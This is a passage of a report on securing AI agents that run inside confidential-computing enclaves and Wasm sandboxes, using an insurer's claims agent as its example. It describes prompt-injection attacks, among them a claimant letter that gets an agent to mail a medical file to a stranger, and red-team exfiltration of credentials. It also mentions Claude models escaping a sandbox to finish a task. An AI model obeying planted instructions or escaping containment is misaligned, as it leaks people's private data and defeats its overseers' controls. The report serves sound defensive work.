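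The bound offers almost no protection for small secrets. A password or a client's name and diagnosis takes up a few dozen bytes and would fit into a single reply many times over. To protect such information, an insurer has to keep it away from the model or restrict the model's replies. A reply that must be one of 16 categories carries at most four bits, about a two-thousandth of the ceiling for the 500-token reply.

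### What Twine lets through

One of Twine's five design requirements is to prevent covert channels through the operating system's services. Its permission checks and file encryption serve this purpose. Its stricter network configuration does too, because a module with direct access to sockets could hide information in the details of its calls.

The insurer can still see each file's name, size and access times. Ménétrey and colleagues acknowledge that calls to the host can also reveal usage patterns and the calls' arguments. File sizes are visible in steps of 4 KiB, so the size of a file of up to 1 MiB could convey up to eight bits each time the insurer looked. A name that the module chose could convey more.

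Twine therefore falls well short of Ryoan's rules, partly because it is meant to run existing programs that expect ordinary files and network connections. Ryoan denies a module both as soon as private data arrives. Ménétrey and colleagues mention Obliviate, another file system for SGX, which partly hides these patterns and could be adapted for Twine. A simpler option for the brokers would be an inference program that never writes to disk. A model that only answers questions has little need for files, so the insurer and the developer could agree to withhold all file access.

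### What encrypted traffic reveals

Even without files, replies have to travel over a network. Most chat services send a reply as the model generates it, a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words, but each packet's size still depends on the length of the text inside, and its timing depends on how fast the model generates that text.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) tests how much an eavesdropper can learn from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. The researchers trained classifiers on this data to recognise conversations about a chosen sensitive topic. They evaluated 28 models from major providers and found the weakness across the industry. The eavesdropper only has to watch the traffic, without breaking the encryption or interfering with the service.

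*NetEcho* (2025) aims to recover whole conversations from the traffic of seven common types of language model deployment, including some with defences. How much the traffic reveals depends partly on how many tokens share a packet. If each packet holds one token, the packet's size gives a good estimate of the token's length, but if it holds several, an eavesdropper first has to estimate how many there are.

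Neither study is specifically about enclaves, but the same weakness should apply because SGX doesn't change the size or timing of packets. The insurer is also better placed than an ordinary eavesdropper, because its own programs carry every packet out of the enclave and it sees the timing before the internet adds random delays. Forough and colleagues list this kind of leak from token-by-token text generation among the unsolved problems of confidential computing for agents.

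*Whisper Leak* reported the problem to providers and contributed to some providers' first countermeasures. It also assessed three defences and found that each traded off security against performance. Padding the packets hides the length of the text, and sending tokens in larger groups hides more of the timing but makes the reply appear in bursts. SGX-LKL's dummy packets go further by keeping traffic constant, though only between trusted machines. For medical questions, the brokers might prefer to receive each answer as one padded message instead of word by word, which would leave only its timing to hide.

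If every reply had the same size and left on a schedule, the insurer would also lose some of the metadata it watches for signs of misuse. It could still count the requests, but it could no longer tell a one-line answer from a long one.

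## What the sandbox does to a model's tool calls

The fifth premise also covers the effects the model can have. A reply has no effect until a broker reads and acts on it, but an agent can send messages, change records and run programs without waiting for anyone. Suppose the insurer wants its model to do some of the brokers' paperwork, such as reading a claim file and asking the client for a missing document.

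### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. A tool call is a piece of that text, in an agreed format, that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Other software, here called the agent program, acts on the call.

1. The agent program gives the model the broker's request and a list of tools, with a description of each.
2. The model writes the name of the mail tool, a recipient and a message.
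3. The agent program parses this text and may check it against rules.
4. The agent program sends the email or passes the request to software that does.
5. The agent program adds the result, such as "sent", to the text that the model reads next.

Nothing leaves the machine before step 4, so a rule can still stop the email at step 3 or when the agent program tries to connect to the mail service.

Many agent programs reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The agent program reads whatever list of tools a server declares, then sends the server requests. Metere (2026) points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that MCP standardises these messages but does not determine which servers to trust or which tools the agent program may use. Metere's company wanted its agent to use Google's mail, calendar and file servers, so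 Metere designed an extra check that admits a server and limits the agent to certain tools.

How much the Wasm sandbox controls depends on where the action happens.

| Where the action happens | Example | What the sandbox controls | What it doesn't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a Wasm module | A premium calculator | The module's memory, files, connections and function calls | Whether the answer is right |
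| In a function the host supplies | An update to the claims database | Whether the module can call the function | What the function's native code does |
| On a remote service | An email | Whether the module can connect to the service | What the service does with the request |

Wasm is most useful for code that the model writes, because the insurer can run the code without reviewing it. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) presents ToolPro, a system in which a model writes a short program that combines several tool calls. The program runs in Wasm with no permissions of its own and can affect the outside world only through a single host function, so all the checks can go in one place. ToolPro also records which changes the program has already made, so a program that fails halfway can run again without, for example, sending a client the same email twice.

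The insurer can't read messages that the agent program encrypts inside the enclave, just as it can't read replies to the brokers. A rule about recipients would therefore have to be part of the attested software, unless the brokers let the insurer run its own mail relay and see the medical details.

### Capabilities and ambient authority

Most programs run with ambient authority, meaning they can use anything the account running them can use. A spreadsheet program that a manager opens can also read the manager's private letters. Under a capability system such as WASI, the program could read only the files someone had given it access to.

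Agents often have ambient authority too. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys and only 21.9% give agents their own identities. An agent with a shared key can do whatever the key allows, even if its task needs much less.

WASI grants access to a folder by giving the module a handle, a number that stands for that folder. The module can open files only by naming a handle and a path inside the folder. If its only handle stands for the folder of open claims, it cannot name the payroll folder, and the runtime rejects any path that leads out of the claims folder. Ménétrey and colleagues compare this to chroot, a Unix command that makes one folder look like the whole file system.

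Twine's lists of permitted network addresses are similarly exact. The range 203.0.113.0/28, for example, covers the 16 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.15, so a connection to 203.0.113.9 would succeed and one to 203.0.113.40 would fail. But an address identifies only a machine. Thousands of companies may use the same mail service, and an address rule cannot restrict which account sends a message or who receives it.

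### Wasm runtimes for agent tools

Companies already offer Wasm sandboxes for agent tools. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* describes an open-source runtime meant to replace ordinary MCP servers, which run with the same privileges as the program that hosts them. Wassette runs each tool as a Wasm component and denies it all access by default. A sample policy lets a tool read and write one workspace folder, read one settings file and contact one web host. Users can also limit a tool's memory and withdraw permissions.

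Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) demonstrates this with a tool that fetches web pages. When the agent needs a page from a new site, Wassette prompts the user to allow that site's domain. Containers, the usual alternative, also isolate tools, but Microsoft says they make it harder to restrict which web domains a tool may contact. Wassette's drawback is that developers have to rewrite existing MCP servers as Wasm components. It is also not ready for production, according to the project description reproduced in Gitpedia's *Wassette*. The latest release listed there is from February 2026.

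A sandbox can also show what a tool reveals to the model. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and Singer, 2026) runs tools under WASI and traces whether data from files or settings ends up in text that the model will read. The insurer could use such a test before approving a tool that another company wrote.

Wassette runs on Wasmtime, which doesn't support SGX, so the insurer couldn't simply move it into an enclave. Microsoft also wants agents to find and load missing tools by themselves. But the insurer needs to settle the rules in advance, because the brokers' attestation might not cover a tool that the agent loaded later. The attested policy would have to limit any future tool, for instance by giving it no network access.

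### One folder and one mail service

Suppose the insurer lets the agent read one folder, which holds the open claims, and send messages through one mail service. If the sandbox works, the agent cannot:

- open payroll records or any other file outside the folder
- change or delete the claim files, because it may only read them
- connect to any server except the mail service
- start other programs on the insurer's machine

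These limits hold for an opaque model, whatever it has learned to do. But the agent can still cause harm with the mail service alone. It could:

- send a client's medical history to a stranger
- tell a client that the insurer has rejected a valid claim
- ask clients, in the insurer's name, to pay premiums into the wrong account
- persuade an employee with wider access to do something the sandbox forbids
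- send so many messages that other mail providers block the insurer

The model could also hide data in an ordinary letter, which padding doesn't prevent. The sandbox would allow all of this because its rules cover the connection, not the messages sent over it. The insurer can add rules about the messages.

| Extra rule | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the client and broker on the claim may receive mail | Mail to strangers | False statements to the client |
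| At most 20 messages a day | Floods of mail | Up to 20 harmful messages |
| Only approved form letters | Invented decisions and payment requests | The wrong letter, or a letter at the wrong time |
| A broker approves each message | Whatever the broker notices | Whatever the broker misses |

Microsoft (2026) offers rules of this general kind for MCP tools. The rules can allow, deny or rate-limit a tool when the agent calls it, and developers can keep them outside the application's code. Form letters are the strictest option in the table that needs no human. Like a classifier's fixed categories, they leave little room for hidden data. But the model could no longer answer an unusual question in its own words, which may be why the insurer wanted a language model.

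Permissions should also end with the task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes revocable capabilities for coding agents. The insurer could similarly open one client's folder for one job and close it afterwards, so a mistake would expose one medical history instead of hundreds.

### Confused deputies and planted instructions

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the textbook case, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. Capabilities prevent this because the user would have to supply one for the output file and has none for the billing file.

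Restricting which tools an agent can call doesn't fully prevent outsiders from misusing those tools. If an insurer lets an agent send mail for brokers, the agent decides how to use that permission based on everything it reads. A claimant can't use the mail service directly, but a letter from the claimant can influence how the agent uses it.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text where a model will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Forough and colleagues explain that ordinary services check permissions when one program calls another, while an agent's permissions depend partly on natural language, including its instructions and the conversation so far. A model can't reliably tell a genuine instruction from a planted one by its form. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant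 leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

The planted text can also be in a tool's description. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, warns that a malicious description can lead a model to take unauthorised actions even when the user has to approve them. *SoK* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agent skills, which are reusable instructions or programs. A container or a Wasm runtime can isolate a skill made of code, but for a skill written in plain language, the only barrier is the model's tendency to follow the right instructions, which prompt injection bypasses.

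Encryption, attestation and the runtime's list of allowed services can all work correctly without stopping a model from following instructions planted in its input. Suppose a claimant's letter contains a line telling the agent to forward the whole file to an outside address. The broker's software checks the enclave's attestation and sends the letter in encrypted form. The enclave runs exactly the code that everyone approved, but the model treats the planted line as part of its task and calls the mail tool. The runtime allows the call because the mail service is on its list. The file, which includes the client's medical history, is encrypted on its way to the mail service and then delivered to a stranger.

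An attested guardrail like that of Jin and colleagues might catch the message, but the attestation would prove only that the guardrail had run. A rule that limits recipients would stop this message however convincing the letter was, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

### Where the trust boundary ends

Forough and colleagues define tool-call integrity as a security goal with two parts. Whoever controls the infrastructure must not be able to alter a tool call or its arguments, and the system must release the call only under the intended policy. An enclave helps with both, although a call delivered unaltered can still be a mistake. The insurer can't rewrite a recipient's address inside protected memory, and attestation can identify the program that applies the policy.

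In the survey's model of a protected agent, the language model, its memory, its passwords and the policy checks can all sit inside one attested boundary, while external tools remain outside. Once the agent passes a message to the mail service, the mail provider's security and policies determine what happens to the message. Attesting the service too would help the brokers check its software, but an attested tool can still return false or harmful information.

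According to *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025), MCP has no built-in way to verify where a message came from or whether someone changed it in transit, so developers often add their own cryptography.

Trust is harder to establish across longer chains of agents. Suppose a broker asks the insurer's agent to collect a missing document. The agent passes the job to a scheduling agent at another company, which uses a third company's mail tool. Each party can verify the next one's attestation, but the broker still needs to know whether to trust the last. Forough and colleagues say the answer depends on what each attestation claims and what each party may delegate. No current TEE design supports such chains natively, and nobody has proposed a complete method for combining the evidence, including how to detect outdated attestations and withdraw permissions.

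Otsuka and colleagues report a similar gap in identity systems. Each step in a chain should narrow the permissions it passes on. OAuth, a widely used system for granting one program access to another, handles a single step well, but no deployed standard verifies this narrowing across several steps.

Even a complete chain of attestations would not show that the agents had preserved the broker's intention. The broker asked for one document, but by the third agent the request might have become a demand for the client's full medical record, with every agent in the chain running approved code.

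### Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents Omega, a system that combines protected hardware with rules on tool calls. Omega runs many agents inside one AMD confidential virtual machine and the model on a confidential NVIDIA GPU. Agents have no direct network access and must send every request to a tool or another agent through a program called the orchestrator, which checks the request against a policy and records it in a tamper-evident log.

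A policy can name the permitted servers, functions and arguments, limit the number of calls, or require the user's consent. The insurer's policy could allow a call only if the server is the mail service, the recipient is on a list and the agent has sent fewer than 20 messages. The orchestrator applies the policy outside the agent, so a planted instruction can't disable it even if the model follows that instruction.

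Omega's attestation covers the platform, the GPU, the model, the agent's code and the policy. Measuring the platform takes 8.3 seconds and the model 15.6, but Omega can reuse those results and measure only what is new. Adding a request and its result takes about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues also verified the attestation protocol with a proof tool, assuming that the hardware's reports are accurate.

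The policies were tested against five kinds of attack, using GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They reduced the attacks' success rate from 90 to 100%, depending on the kind, to zero. For attacks that tried to alter a legitimate action, such as by changing the amount of a payment, this result relied on the user refusing to confirm the altered action. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model to answer.

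The results show that the policies block what they forbid. The team wrote a policy for each kind of attack and tested it with imitation tools that reported whether the attack had worked. An insurer, however, would have to write its rules before knowing what an attacker might try. The prototype also lacked the hardware barriers that the design includes between agents and the orchestrator, so the tests don't show whether an agent could break through to the orchestrator.

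Blocking an attack also didn't restore the agent's usefulness. Bodea and colleagues counted how often the model made the right tool call for the user's task.

| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The policy helped a little because the model could try again after a refusal. But a claimant's letter that can no longer be used to steal a file might still stop the agent from handling the claim.

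Omega treats the operator as the adversary, and the agent's provider and its users supply the policies. The insurer would also need to help set them, for example through a baseline policy that no broker could loosen. The insurer would then know which actions the agent could take, even though it couldn't read the claims. The insurer could also use Wasm for individual tools inside the virtual machine, although Omega doesn't.

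### AttestMCP

AttestMCP tries to make the Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself safer. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in MCP. Tool servers declare their own capabilities without proof. They can also send the model text that looks as if the user wrote it. Finally, the model reads the output of all its servers together, so one malicious server can influence how the model uses another.

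*MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* describes the declarations more favourably, as a list that prevents a server from using undeclared functions. Maloyan and Namiot respond that the specification doesn't require anyone to enforce the list on each message. An insurer should therefore check what its own agent program enforces.

In AttestMCP, "attestation" refers to a certificate, signed by an authority, that lists what a server may do. Each message carries a code that proves which server sent it, plus a timestamp and a random number that prevent reuse. The agent program labels text that comes from a server, and the user must approve any data transfer between servers. Forough and colleagues classify AttestMCP as TEE-backed, but its published design doesn't require protected hardware, and a certificate alone doesn't show what code a server is running.

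Maloyan and Namiot tested 847 attack scenarios on three models from 2024. Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time with ordinary function calls, 52.8% with MCP and 12.4% with AttestMCP. AttestMCP added 8.3 milliseconds to each message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the agent program had stored the result of the certificate check.

The 12.4% is probably too low for AttestMCP's default settings. It includes an 8.7% success rate for attacks that spread from one server to another, which in a separate comparison was the rate when no data could pass between servers.

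| Data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| With the user's approval (AttestMCP's default) | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The strictest setting stopped most of the attacks, but it also blocked about a third of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. The same problem arises with the insurer's paperwork, because the agent has to put information from the claims folder into an email. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation was less effective than either restriction, and 47.2% of the attacks still succeeded.

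When an attacker controlled one server, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time if it was the only server and 78.3% of the time if it was one of five. Newer models may resist these attacks better, so the figures are more useful for comparing settings than for estimating today's risk. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to harmful content in documents that the agent had good reason to read, and say that no protocol can fix this.

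### How Anthropic limits its agents

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described the company's experience containing Claude in three products. In the chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, which works on a developer's own computer, has a sandbox that limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork is for people who may not understand technical commands, so its code runs in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user selects, and the user's passwords stay outside the machine.

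Anthropic had first relied on asking Claude Code's users for permission. Users approved about 93% of requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests piled up. The high approval rate casts doubt on Maloyan and Namiot's tests, which assumed that users would review each request carefully, although it could partly mean that most requests were harmless. With the sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%.

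The failures mostly happened at the boundary of the isolated environment. In an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and the agent sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's own defences didn't help because the instructions came from its legitimate user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have stopped the leak.

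In another case, an outside researcher showed that data could leave Cowork through Anthropic's own online service, which Cowork has to contact to work. The network rule approved the service's address, but the service also accepted uploads to other customers' accounts. Anthropic now has a filter that accepts only requests tied to the user's own session, and it treats each approved address as a "capability grant" for everything the service there can do. Similarly, the insurer should limit the agent to sending mail from the insurer's own account, since a mail service may also offer file storage.

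Anthropic reports that the standard virtual machines and sandboxes held up, while the parts it had built itself were more likely to fail. The insurer's equivalent parts would include the recipient rules and any custom layer around WASI. Security teams at Anthropic's customers complained that their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

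### Narrow authority and useful agents

Anthropic's experience supports the view that limiting a model's authority is the most dependable defence. A limit works the same way whether a harmful action results from a malicious user, a planted instruction or the model's own behaviour. Defences that depend on a model's judgment are less reliable. On one benchmark, the success rate of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% for single attempts, but 5 to 6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. A system that automatically approves Claude Code's safer commands misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

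The case for giving an agent broad authority is that a tightly limited one can't do much of the work people want from it. Claude Code needs access to files, commands and often a network connection to be useful. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine and has made its developers more productive. As agents improve, people also lose more by not using them.

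These positions are partly compatible, because a firm outer limit can make it safer to give an agent more freedom within it. They conflict when the task requires dangerous access. An agent that settles claims has to be able to pay people, and a sandbox can eliminate that risk only by blocking the payments.

Anthropic can give its agents broad access partly because it can train the model, watch its behaviour and investigate what went wrong. An insurer locked out of its model can do little of this, so it has more reason to keep permissions narrow. It also has to test that the limits work, because Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

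The insurer could begin without giving the agent any mail access. The agent would write drafts, and the brokers would send them from their own accounts. A tired broker might still send a bad letter, but a planted instruction could no longer make the agent send one. If the drafts proved reliable, the insurer could let the agent send form letters to clients and leave payments and unusual messages to the brokers.
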